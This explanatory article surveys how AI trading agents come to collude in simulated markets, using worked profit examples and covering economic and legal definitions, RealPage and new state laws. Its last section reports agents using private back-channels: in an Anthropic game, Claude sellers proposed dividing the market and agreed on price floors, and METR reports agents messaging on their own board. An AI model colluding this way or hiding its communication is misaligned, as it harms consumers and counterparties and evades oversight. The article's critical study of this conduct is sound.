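# Collusion among AI trading agents: how coordination arises without human instruction

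## How trading agents and their markets work

A trading agent is a computer program that chooses its own orders or prices in a market to pursue a stated goal, usually profit. Firms have used automated traders for decades, but the older programs followed rules written by people. Two newer kinds decide for themselves how to trade. A learning agent finds a strategy by trial and error. An LLM agent uses a large language model, which reads a text description of the market and writes back an order or a price. When several such agents share a market, with no instruction beyond making money, they sometimes coordinate instead of competing, which raises their profits at the expense of whoever trades with them. Economists call this collusion. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from simulated markets, and much of it depends on how researchers designed the agents and the market's rules.

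### Learning agents

A learning agent starts with no strategy at all. The usual way to build one in this research is Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward). The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every move it can make. Each cell holds an estimate of what that move is worth in that situation, counting later profits as well as the immediate one. After each round the agent corrects a single cell, the one for the move it has just made:

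new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × value of the best move in the situation that followed)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. If the old estimate is 300, the profit is 16, the best next value is 310, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, then the latest experience is worth 16 + 0.95 × 310 = 310.5, and the estimate rises from 300 to about 301.6. The agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate. It occasionally picks one at random to learn about moves it would otherwise neglect, and it does this less often over time.

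The method is slow. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave two sellers a choice of 15 prices and let each remember only the last pair of prices. The sellers began with no knowledge of demand or of each other. Each seller's table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each of 225 situations, and with mid-range settings the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. Because each seller learns while its rival is also learning, no general theorem guarantees that the pair will settle. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check afterwards, and counted a session as finished once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In a securities market the table looks much the same, except that the agents choose quantities to buy or sell. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading,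 Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, defined a situation by the last price, the last value of the asset and its current value.

### LLM agents

An LLM agent can produce a plausible order in the first round, without first practicing in the market, because the model's training text already covers markets, auctions and cartels. Each round, an ordinary program assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and carries out the actions specified in the answer.

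Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, print a typical prompt. It describes the model as an automated trading agent, explains the rules in plain words and sets the goal of maximising total profit over all periods. A table below these instructions lists the asset's value, the agent's own order, the total of all orders, the price and the profit for up to 30 past periods. The model replies with a number and a note to itself of at most 60 words, which is included in the next prompt. The prompt does not mention competition, collusion or punishment.

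Other designs add memory or communication. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let each agent add one entry per round to a permanent memory and keep a scratchpad for longer plans. Their sellers could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. Researchers often use the term "tool" for an action, such as placing an order or sending a message, that the surrounding program performs when the model requests it in the right form. Messages are usually non-binding. In a variant with a message channel, Tran and Yu told their traders that messages affect neither prices nor profits. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) limits communication to a menu. Before listing its goods, each seller announces a truthful, deceptive or loss-leading strategy, or stays silent, and it need not follow the strategy it announced.

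An LLM agent's model does not change during a session, so the agent learns about its market only through the text in its prompt. This makes it sensitive to wording in a way that an agent using a table of numbers is not. Tran and Yu described the same market in two ways to a small model trading alone. The best order was 0.50 units per unit of value, but the model ordered 0.66 under their main prompt and 1.32 under a terser one. LLM agents and reinforcement-learning agents can also overlap, since Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning in the same markets.

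### The markets

In the simplest market in these experiments, sellers post prices and buyers choose among them. This is called Bertrand competition. If the sellers offer the same good and every buyer takes the cheapest, a seller can win all the customers by undercutting the others by a cent, and competition pushes the price down to cost. Experimenters tend to weaken this effect. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the two products are close substitutes, so a seller that raises its price loses customers gradually. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Competing sellers charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.9. Both sellers see every past price.

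A sealed-bid batch auction collects orders over an interval and clears them together. No trader sees the others' orders beforehand. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that sorting the bids from high to low traces out demand, sorting the asks from low to high traces out supply, and one price clears the market where the two cross. Suppose three buyers bid 103, 101 and 98 for one unit each, while three sellers ask 97, 100 and 102. Two units trade at a single price between 100 and 101.

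In a continuous double auction, the form that most large stock exchanges use, the market displays the highest outstanding bid and the lowest outstanding ask, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts the other side's terms. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran such a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all of them LLM agents. If the best bid is $1.90 and the best ask is $2.10, a buyer's offer of $1.95 becomes the new best bid, an offer of $2.10 or more trades at once at $2.10, and the exchange rejects an offer of $1.85. Each agent sees these quotes, past offers and its own limit, which is the most it can pay or the least it can accept, but not the other agents' limits. An economist who knows all the limits can calculate that the market should settle at $2.00 with six trades per round.

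Human traders in Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments got close to the equilibrium price within five rounds. The LLM agents did not fully reach it. In the best case, a market of GPT-5.4-mini agents, the average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and prices were scattered around equilibrium about three times as widely as among Smith's subjects. Agents running on the larger GPT-5.4 haggled in one-cent steps and completed only two to four trades per round. A price above equilibrium may therefore result from clumsy trading rather than coordination.

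The market of Agrawal and colleagues is called a continuous double auction, but it matches orders only once, at the end of each round, and each matched pair trades at the average of its bid and ask. Five sellers value a lot of metal at $80, and five buyers value it at $100. Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price. But with equal numbers on both sides and identical valuations, any price from $80 to $100 would clear this market, so $90 is a reasonable midpoint rather than a price determined by supply and demand.

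The last form is a securities market in which orders move the price, based on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker, who stands ready to trade with everyone, sees only the sum of all orders and cannot tell whose they are. Heavy buying suggests good news, so the market maker raises the price. An informed trader who buys a lot therefore raises the price that it and the other informed traders pay. Dou and colleagues put learning agents into a version of this market, with a new asset every period, and Tran and Yu put in LLM agents as well. Informed traders in this market collude by trading less than they otherwise would, whereas sellers collude by charging more.

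### Two traders and one asset

To illustrate the incentives, suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price. Each unit either trader orders raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If the first buys *x* units and the second buys *y*, the gain on each unit is 12 − *x* − *y*, so the first trader's profit is *x* × (12 − *x* − *y*).

For a given *y*, the two factors in that product add up to 12 − *y*. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the trader's best order is half of 12 − *y*. When both traders reason this way, the only pair of orders that are best responses to each other is 4 and 4, since half of 12 − 4 is 4. The price rises by 8, each unit gains 4, and each trader earns 16.

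Now suppose they act as one firm. Together they buy *X* units and earn *X* × (12 − *X*), which is largest at *X* = 6. Each buys 3, the gain per unit is 6, and each earns 18. But if one trader sticks to 3, the other earns most by buying half of 12 − 3, or 4.5. The price then rises by 7.5, which leaves a gain of 4.5 per unit. The second trader earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and the first earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

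| Orders | Price rise | Gain per unit | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competing) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 (restrained) | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 and 4.5 (one restrained) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

The fixed price response is a simplification. A market maker who noticed that informed traders had become cautious would infer more from each unit of order flow and move the price further. Tran and Yu hold the response fixed in their main LLM runs too, and restraint there raises profits by the same ratio, 18 to 16, or 12.5 per cent. Their formulas also cover a market maker who adjusts. With that adjustment, the price in their baseline market moves by 0.50 per unit under restraint, up from 0.47 under competition, and the profit gain from restraint falls to about 6 per cent. The extra profit then comes from the noise traders, whereas under a fixed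 response it comes from the market maker.

### The two benchmarks

In this example, 16 is the competitive benchmark, also called the Nash outcome, which is what each agent earns when all of them maximize their own profit in a single round. The joint-profit benchmark, also called the monopoly or cartel outcome, is 18, which is what each earns when they behave as one firm. "Competitive" means that the traders present compete with each other, however few there are. With three traders instead of two, each earns 9 by competing and 12 by holding back, so they gain more from restraint, but there is also one more trader who might not hold back.

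Researchers usually score a market on a scale from 0 (the competitive benchmark) to 1 (the joint-profit benchmark). Calvano and colleagues apply the scale to profits, so a trader earning 17 in the example would score 0.5. Tran and Yu also apply it to the size of orders, which can give a very different score. If both traders buy only 2 units, the gain per unit is 8 and each earns 16, exactly the competitive profit. They score 0 on the profit scale but 2 on the order scale, twice as far from competition as a perfect cartel. A similar gap appeared in Tran and Yu's pricing game, where an untrained small language model set prices that scored 13 on the price scale but earned about an eighth of the competitive profit.

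### One round and many

If the two traders meet only once, they will not both limit their orders to 3. A trader that expects the other to buy 3 earns the most by buying 4.5. The best response to 4.5 is 3.75, the best response to 3.75 is 4.125, and the orders converge on 4, the only order at which neither trader can earn more by changing its own. Promising beforehand to buy 3 does not change this, because each trader would still earn more by buying 4.5 if the other kept the promise. Each therefore earns 16, although each would have earned 18 if both had bought 3.

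When trading is repeated, an order today can affect how a rival trades later. A trader that earns 20.25 today by buying more than 3 may face a rival that buys 4 tomorrow, and then earn 16 instead of the 18 it could have kept earning. Whether this deters the trader depends on how much it values later profits and whether the rival can detect the larger order. Sellers who post prices can see a rival's price cut directly. In a securities market, however, a price rise of 7.5 might mean that the other trader bought 4.5, or that it bought 3 as agreed while noise traders bought another 1.5.

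Traders' behavior also depends on whether they know when the market will close. In a known last round, they have no later rounds to consider, so both buy 4. Their choices in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so they buy 4 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, however, cites a 2012 experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which human subjects kept up collusion by talking even where backward induction rules it out. The model of Dou and colleagues has no final round, and Tran and Yu tell their agents only that the market repeats for many periods.

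Learning agents respond to these conditions roughly as the theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues removed their sellers' memory, so that no seller could react to a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level. Making the sellers short-sighted had a similar effect. They captured over 80 per cent of the gap between competitive and joint profit at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 16 per cent at 0.35, and up to 12 points of that 16 could come from the coarse list of prices available to them. Below 0.35 the share rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also disrupts learning.

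## What counts as collusion in economics, in law and in AI research

Two traders who each buy 3 units, when competition would lead each to buy 4, may have agreed to hold back. Alternatively, each may expect the other to retaliate against a larger order, or both may happen to be cautious. Whoever trades with them loses the same amount in every case. Economists, courts and AI researchers disagree about which of these cases is collusion, so the same experiment can be evidence of collusion under one definition but not another.

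### Competing definitions

The broadest definition of collusion depends only on the outcome. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as a situation in which independent pricing algorithms "may learn to exhibit or even sustain supracompetitive prices", meaning prices above the competitive benchmark. A researcher can check for such prices in a simulation without knowing how the agents work.

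Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that high prices are a product of collusion rather than collusion itself. Firms could, for instance, raise prices without colluding by lobbying a government to impose a minimum price. By his definition, firms collude when their strategies contain a reward–punishment scheme. Rivals reward a firm that keeps its price high by keeping theirs high too, and punish a firm that undercuts them, for example by cutting their own prices.

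Suppose the two traders each buy 3, and each will go back to buying 4 for good if the other ever buys more than 3. A trader that buys 4.5 instead gains 2.25 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters any trader whose discount factor is above about 0.53. A threat to buy 4 for a single round would never deter a trader, because the loss of 2 is smaller than the gain. Harrington adds that the punishment must be credible, which means that the firms would want to carry it out if a rival deviated. Buying 4 is credible because it is the best response to a rival that also buys 4.

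Whether firms break competition law depends on how they came to hold back from competing. Two firms can legally run the scheme Harrington describes, provided they arrived at it without an agreement.

In AI research, Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". This covers harms other than high prices but excludes a cartel that operates openly, which an economist would count. In their measurements, however, they look for coordination combined with prices above the competitive level, whether or not it is secret. They measure coordination by having a second language model read each seller's private reasoning, but not its messages, and score it from 1 to 4. Ghaemi's survey of the field, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, starts from a definition that doesn't require secrecy: coordination among competitors that benefits them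 and harms third parties.

Most of these definitions use words that imply a state of mind. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say they use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, not to attribute intent or moral agency to the software. Experimenters can usually work with that meaning, but courts often cannot, because many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or understood.

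### Explicit, tacit and accidental

In explicit collusion, agents make their arrangement through messages. In tacit collusion, they send no messages, and each holds back from competing because it has observed how the others respond to its prices or trades. The boundary is less clear when a price itself serves as a signal. Agrawal and colleagues count it as tacit collusion when a seller lowers its asking price by one cent in a stagnant market to show that it wants to cooperate. Ghaemi adds a covert type, in which agents hide their arrangement inside messages that look innocent.

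Agents can also arrive at high prices with no coordination of either kind. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) calls this "naive" collusion. It studies bandit algorithms, which try different prices and track how much profit each one has earned. Firms that run such experiments independently can end up with prices that look collusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) identifies one cause, a statistical link between the agents' estimates that it calls spontaneous coupling. For example, if two sellers happen to raise their prices at the same time, both record good profits for the high price, although neither would have done well by raising its price alone.

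It is uncertain how often "spurious" collusion would happen outside a simulation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that it becomes unlikely in many environments when algorithms without memory change their prices at different times. Under the same conditions, algorithms that can respond to a rival's current price sustain reward–punishment schemes much more robustly.

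An experimenter can distinguish tacit collusion from accident by changing one trader's order and observing how the other trader responds. If the experimenter raises the first trader's order from 3 to 4.5 and the second keeps buying 3, the second is not punishing the first. If the second switches to 4, it may be punishing the first, although it might also have switched after any other change.

### The collusion index

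The formula behind the usual scale from 0 to 1, the collusion index, is:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint profit − competitive profit)

For the two traders, an average profit of 17 gives (17 − 16) / (18 − 16) = 0.5. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses prices in the formula instead of profits. In the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, an average price of 1.775 gives an index of (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.67.

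Traders can reach an index of 0.5 in different ways. Each earns about 17 if both buy 3.7 units, which is mild restraint, or if both buy 2.3, which is more restraint than a perfect cartel would choose. Averaging their profits can also hide one trader exploiting the other. If one buys 3 units and its rival buys 4.5 to take advantage, their average profit of 16.875 still gives an index of 0.44.

The index also doesn't indicate why prices are high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, which reached an average index of 0.668, and then switched off learning to test the sellers' strategies. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then nearly always returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as punishment. But in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced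 price *increase*, which is hard to explain as punishment. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, yet the best possible deviation, which the researchers calculated exactly, raised a seller's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. These sellers therefore collude by the outcome definition but not by Harrington's, because nothing in their strategies makes every deviation unprofitable.

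Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found more mixed results using a different learning algorithm. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could gain by deviating, but typically by only a few hundredths of a per cent, so the lack of punishment made little difference.

In real markets, the index is hard to calculate because it requires the competitive price, and outsiders rarely know the costs and demand needed to work that out.

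### Hard cases

Sellers that match each other's prices to the penny may be colluding or competing, since competition between sellers of the same good pushes every price down to cost. Matching price *changes* are no better as evidence. Harrington gives the example of petrol stations that all raise their prices by about the same amount after the wholesale price goes up. Alternatively, one station may have raised its price as an invitation to collude, which the rest accepted by following. An observer has to know whether costs changed to tell these apart. Price matching can also be part of a punishment scheme, because a seller that cuts its price wins no customers and earns less on each sale if a rival matches every cut at once.

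Copies of one language model, given the same prompt and the same history, tend to choose alike. Two copies that each buy 4 units are competing, but if each buys 3 because the model is cautious by default, they score a perfect 1 on the index with no agreement and no threat. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which copies independently arrive at similar strategies, from a stronger form, in which they choose a strategy that they implicitly understand to be shared. In a 2017 note that Harrington quotes, the US Department of Justice explained that if competing firms unknowingly buy the same pricing software, their prices may align although the firms have reached no agreement. A firm that chose a model because its rivals used it would be in a weaker position, since it would not have acted unknowingly.

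Suppose that a buyer and a seller in the market of Agrawal and colleagues privately arrange to trade with each other at $89, and time their orders so that no other seller can fill the bid. The price is below the $90 benchmark, so the index does not show a problem. Harrington's definition does not fit either, because it concerns firms that keep prices up together. But the arrangement is secretive cooperation, and it harms the sellers who lost the chance to trade. It is also an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule against cartels, also covers agreements between firms that do not compete with each other, and US law covers any contract that unreasonably restrains trade. However, every sale excludes other sellers, so a court would ask how much the arrangement restricted competition in the market as a whole.

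The last case is an offer to collude that nobody accepts. A seller that proposes a minimum price and gets no answer has raised no prices and made no agreement. The offer may still register in an experiment, because the evaluator used by Agrawal and colleagues scores each seller separately, whatever the others do. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned his counterpart at Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20 per cent. The Braniff president recorded the call and did not accept. A US federal appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could amount to attempted monopolisation, which requires no agreement. That theory applied because the two airlines together dominated the Dallas–Fort Worth airport, so it would not cover a small trader in a large market.

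### Agreement in competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. In 1911 the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, and later rulings replaced the three terms with the single concept of an agreement. The court described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" in 1946 and as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" in 1984.

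In Harrington's account of collusion, firms communicate, then adopt a scheme of rewards and punishments, and then prices rise. The high prices and the scheme itself are both legal in the United States. Firms are liable for how they arrived at the scheme, and in practice courts almost always want evidence that they communicated. An explicit promise is enough, but less direct exchanges can also qualify if they leave each firm confident that the others will go along.

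Lawyers use the term conscious parallelism when firms only watch each other's prices and avoid undercutting each other. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1993 that this is not in itself unlawful. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in a 1988 opinion that such pricing was undesirable, but he could see no workable remedy, since a court cannot sensibly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Harrington adds that collusion is hard to prove because a firm's strategy is in its managers' heads, and the same sequence of prices can often be explained by either competition or collusion.

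Article 101 prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. For an agreement, EU courts require a "concurrence of wills". In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms have not reached an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. But the court has also held that each firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Tacit collusion without any contact between the firms is therefore hard to challenge under EU law as well.

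### When no human asked for the agreement

These rules assume that people made the agreement. Harrington considers managers who independently adopt learning agents, give them only ordinary market data, and do not foresee that the agents will collude. He concludes that their firms do not violate Section 1, because nobody has communicated and no manager shares an understanding with a rival.

A company is liable for antitrust violations by its employees, even when they disobey its instructions, so one might try to treat the software like an employee. The programs themselves would then need a mutual understanding, with each setting a high price on the understanding that the other would do the same. Harrington cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a person in a closed room could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. He acknowledges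 that philosophers dispute this argument, but doubts that judges would accept an agreement between programs in any case.

Gosselin and co-authors, whom Harrington quotes, argue instead that a corporation cannot use its software's autonomy as a defense, since its programmers could have designed the software to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that human managers comply by not communicating about prices. Agents that coordinate only through their prices already meet that standard.

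This answer does not protect a firm whose LLM agents can write to each other. Harrington's argument expressly excludes agents that coordinate through messages unrelated to competing. If one agent proposes a price floor in writing and another accepts, the record closely resembles the evidence used to convict human cartels. It is unclear whether the firm is responsible when no employee wrote, read or wanted those messages, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) treats liability in such cases as an open question in the legal literature. The firm's position is probably worse if a manager has read the messages and left the agents running, because the manager can no longer claim ignorance.

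### Market manipulation

Securities markets have separate rules against manipulation. Section 9(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans matched orders, in which a trader enters an order knowing that someone else is entering an opposite order of about the same size, at about the same time and price. The ban applies only if the trader's purpose is to create a misleading impression of the market. Section 9(a) also bans trading that moves a security's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Since 1976, the Supreme Court has required proof of an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud under Section 10(b), the Act's general anti-fraud provision.

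The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 relies more on effects. Article 12 covers trades, orders and other behaviour likely to give misleading signals or secure an artificial price, and its basic definition does not mention intent. The article also covers people who collaborate to dominate the supply of or demand for a security in a way that fixes its price. A companion directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, but only when it is serious and intentional.

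Two agents that arrange synchronised trades in a chat could therefore fall under the EU rules even if nobody intended it. A US case would have to establish somebody's purpose, and it is uncertain whether an agent's written plan to mislead other traders could count as its owner's. Neither set of rules fits informed traders who merely buy less than they would under competition, since small orders send no obviously false signal. Itay Goldstein, one of the economists who put learning agents into such a market, told Fortune that the bots settle into a pattern in which "they are not acting aggressively". Competition law is probably the better fit if the traders agreed to keep their orders small.

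### RealPage

The best-known litigation over pricing algorithms concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software to landlords. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) explain in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* that the software gathers detailed and partly non-public data on rents and occupancy from its users, and uses competitors' data when recommending a rent to each landlord. Tenants began filing class actions in late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued in August 2024.

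Sugaya and Wolitzky model how an intermediary of this kind could help a cartel. Undercutting is most profitable when demand is high, so if the firms know that demand is high, the cartel has to lower its price to deter them from undercutting. If only the intermediary can see demand, it can do better by reporting the exact level when demand is weak and, above a certain cutoff, reporting only that demand is strong and recommending a single price. The firms then cannot tell when undercutting would be most profitable. Prices stay rigid when demand is strong, and in some periods they exceed what a fully informed monopolist would charge. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the limited evidence on RealPage consistent with this pattern, but they do not claim that the company aims to maximise its clients' joint profit.

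Most of the litigation has ended in settlements. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use landlords' confidential data to help others set rents, and it admitted no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. North Carolina's own case was continuing at that point. Landlords have settled separately, including one in June (Atkins, 2026, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*) and two in September (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

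By mid-October 2026 the federal court in Nashville had also approved the class settlement, worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and before the approval Angeion Group told tenants on the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, that the court had not decided who was right. The settlements therefore leave the main legal question unanswered. They also concern people who chose to feed their data into a common program, rather than independent agents that learn on their own to compete less aggressively.

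### New state laws

Several US states have passed their own laws rather than wait for the courts. California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, it defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the recommended price. The law does not define "coerces". It also aims to make it easier for plaintiffs to get certain conspiracy claims past the first stage of a lawsuit.

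In *Gibson*, a 2025 decision, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp believes this practice would be unlawful under the coercion rule in California's new statute. A case under the statute already targets software that uses competing petrol stations' data to recommend fuel prices and can send those prices directly to the pumps.

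New Jersey has gone further for housing with its FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027 and applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*, this includes using several owners' non-public data to set rents, and giving several owners recommendations from the same or a substantially similar algorithm in a way that facilitates parallel pricing. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law* says that the Act also bars software providers from facilitating tacit agreements, and that New Jersey is the fourth state to expressly regulate rent-setting algorithms. Connecticut also bars certain rent-setting software.

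These laws mainly address shared software and shared data. Two shops that each ask the same commercial language model to respond to the other's public prices might be using a "common pricing algorithm" as California defines it. But they would break the law only if they had conspired or if someone had coerced them. Two shops with different models would probably fall outside the definition.

### Too little law or too much

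Many scholars think the law is too narrow. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees gaps in Article 101 because firms may unwittingly let self-learning systems coordinate prices without human input. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes that US law has such a gap, arguing that courts' reasons for tolerating tacit collusion among human managers do not apply to algorithms.

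Harrington, who does see a gap, notes that a court cannot observe a manager's thoughts but can read a program's code or feed the program invented prices and see how it responds. He therefore proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms that use rewards and punishments to support high prices. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, would extend scrutiny to the prompts of LLM agents. In a small experiment, two such agents divided two products between them within two rounds without being told to coordinate. Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose their prompts and test different wordings before deployment, and they want regulators to define safe harbours for agents that decide independently.

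Others worry that the law may reach too far. Writing for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that vague and inconsistent state laws leave firms unsure how to use pricing software without incurring penalties. A Mint columnist, who nine years earlier had thought the law ill-suited to colluding algorithms, now worries that the doctrine covering them may be too broad.

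Harrington also takes seriously the risk that a ban would catch competitive pricing algorithms. Firms use pricing algorithms to estimate demand and to adjust quickly when conditions change, which can benefit customers. He suggests judging a proposed ban by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that it catches a collusive algorithm divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. A ban that caught 80 per cent of collusive algorithms and 20 per cent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 4. If every feature that helps algorithms collude also helps them price efficiently, no ban will have a high ratio. Bans can also miss some forms of collusion. For example, forbidding algorithms to respond to rivals' prices would not stop the naive collusion of bandit algorithms, which can arise without such responses.

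*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes to test an algorithm's record of prices instead. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) does this by measuring calibrated regret. For each price a seller has charged, an auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best alternative on those same occasions, with its rivals' prices unchanged. A competitive algorithm's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns. For the two traders, regret is zero when both buy 4. When both buy 3, each fails the test with a regret of 2.25 per round, the extra profit it would have made by buying 4.5. A trader that buys 3 only out of caution also fails. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* argues that nothing is lost by forbidding algorithms with such non-competitive outcomes. By Harrington's definition, however, the cautious trader has not colluded.

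## How agents come by a private channel and what they first say in it

Two traders who each buy 3 units instead of 4 must come to expect the same restraint from each other, and the most direct way is to write to each other. Their promises are free to make and not binding, but they help the traders settle on one price or quantity when several would work. To keep these messages secret, the traders need a private channel, which is a way to communicate that is open to some agents and hidden from the rest of the market or its supervisors.

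Experimenters usually supply the channel, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they let sellers message one another. In other simulations, agents use a tool meant for ordinary business, such as email, to fix prices. A designer can also offer a secret channel that agents are free to refuse, or agents can build their own.

Researchers have shown AI agents colluding in simulated markets, both through channels supplied to them and through ordinary business tools. The best test of whether agents accept a secret channel used games instead of markets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages on their own message board, also outside any market.

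### A back-channel between sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game that the company ran with three to eight agents at a time, apparently all Claude models. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, agent 1 wrote that they all paid 10 wholesale, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

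The opening message proposes dividing up the market so that each seller has customers the others leave alone, but names no price. A price floor would be easier to check, because any lower price breaks the agreement, whereas sellers can disagree about where a niche ends. The remark about costs also matters, because a seller with lower costs than its rivals could win a price war, but if costs are equal, every seller would lose its margin.

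Anthropic also ran the game with no direct communication between the agents. It reports that they still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

This result is hard to judge because competing sellers can also match prices, and Anthropic does not report the price level. With a wholesale cost of 10, sellers that all charge 10.01 are competing about as hard as possible, but they have probably stopped competing if they all charge 15. Anthropic also omits the competitive and joint-profit benchmarks, the number of games, the prompt, the exact model and the length of a game. Tran and Yu point out that even a high price would not show whether the sellers would punish one that undercut the others.

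The evidence for the price floors is better because the agents put them in writing. But without the number of games, we can't tell how often agents agreed on a floor, and Anthropic does not report whether they kept to it.

Anthropic links the collusion to the tendency of copies of one model to behave alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name. Similar behaviour can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects. Although the agents could communicate, they all defected at the same time.

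*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found less collusion in a similar market. Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 competed for ten rounds. In each round, every seller posted a price and could send a short non-binding message to the other two. The cheapest seller made the whole sale, and tied sellers split the profit. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or the lowest price stayed at 15 or more.

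Huang and colleagues ran the market five times with each of three prompts. The sellers colluded in one run under the basic prompt, which described the market and told them to maximise total profit. They colluded in none when the prompt also advised them to value long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona. Huang and colleagues suspect that the persona mattered, but the samples are small. If it had no effect, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that all three collusive runs in the last two groups fell in the persona group.

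Huang and colleagues call this tacit collusion and say that it arises even without explicit coordination channels, although their sellers could message each other in every round. If the sellers used those messages to raise prices, the collusion was explicit. Their formal definition also requires that the agents' reactions deter deviations, but in the experiment they measure only how prices change over time. A run in which prices rose gradually because the sellers were slow to undercut each other would therefore count as collusive.

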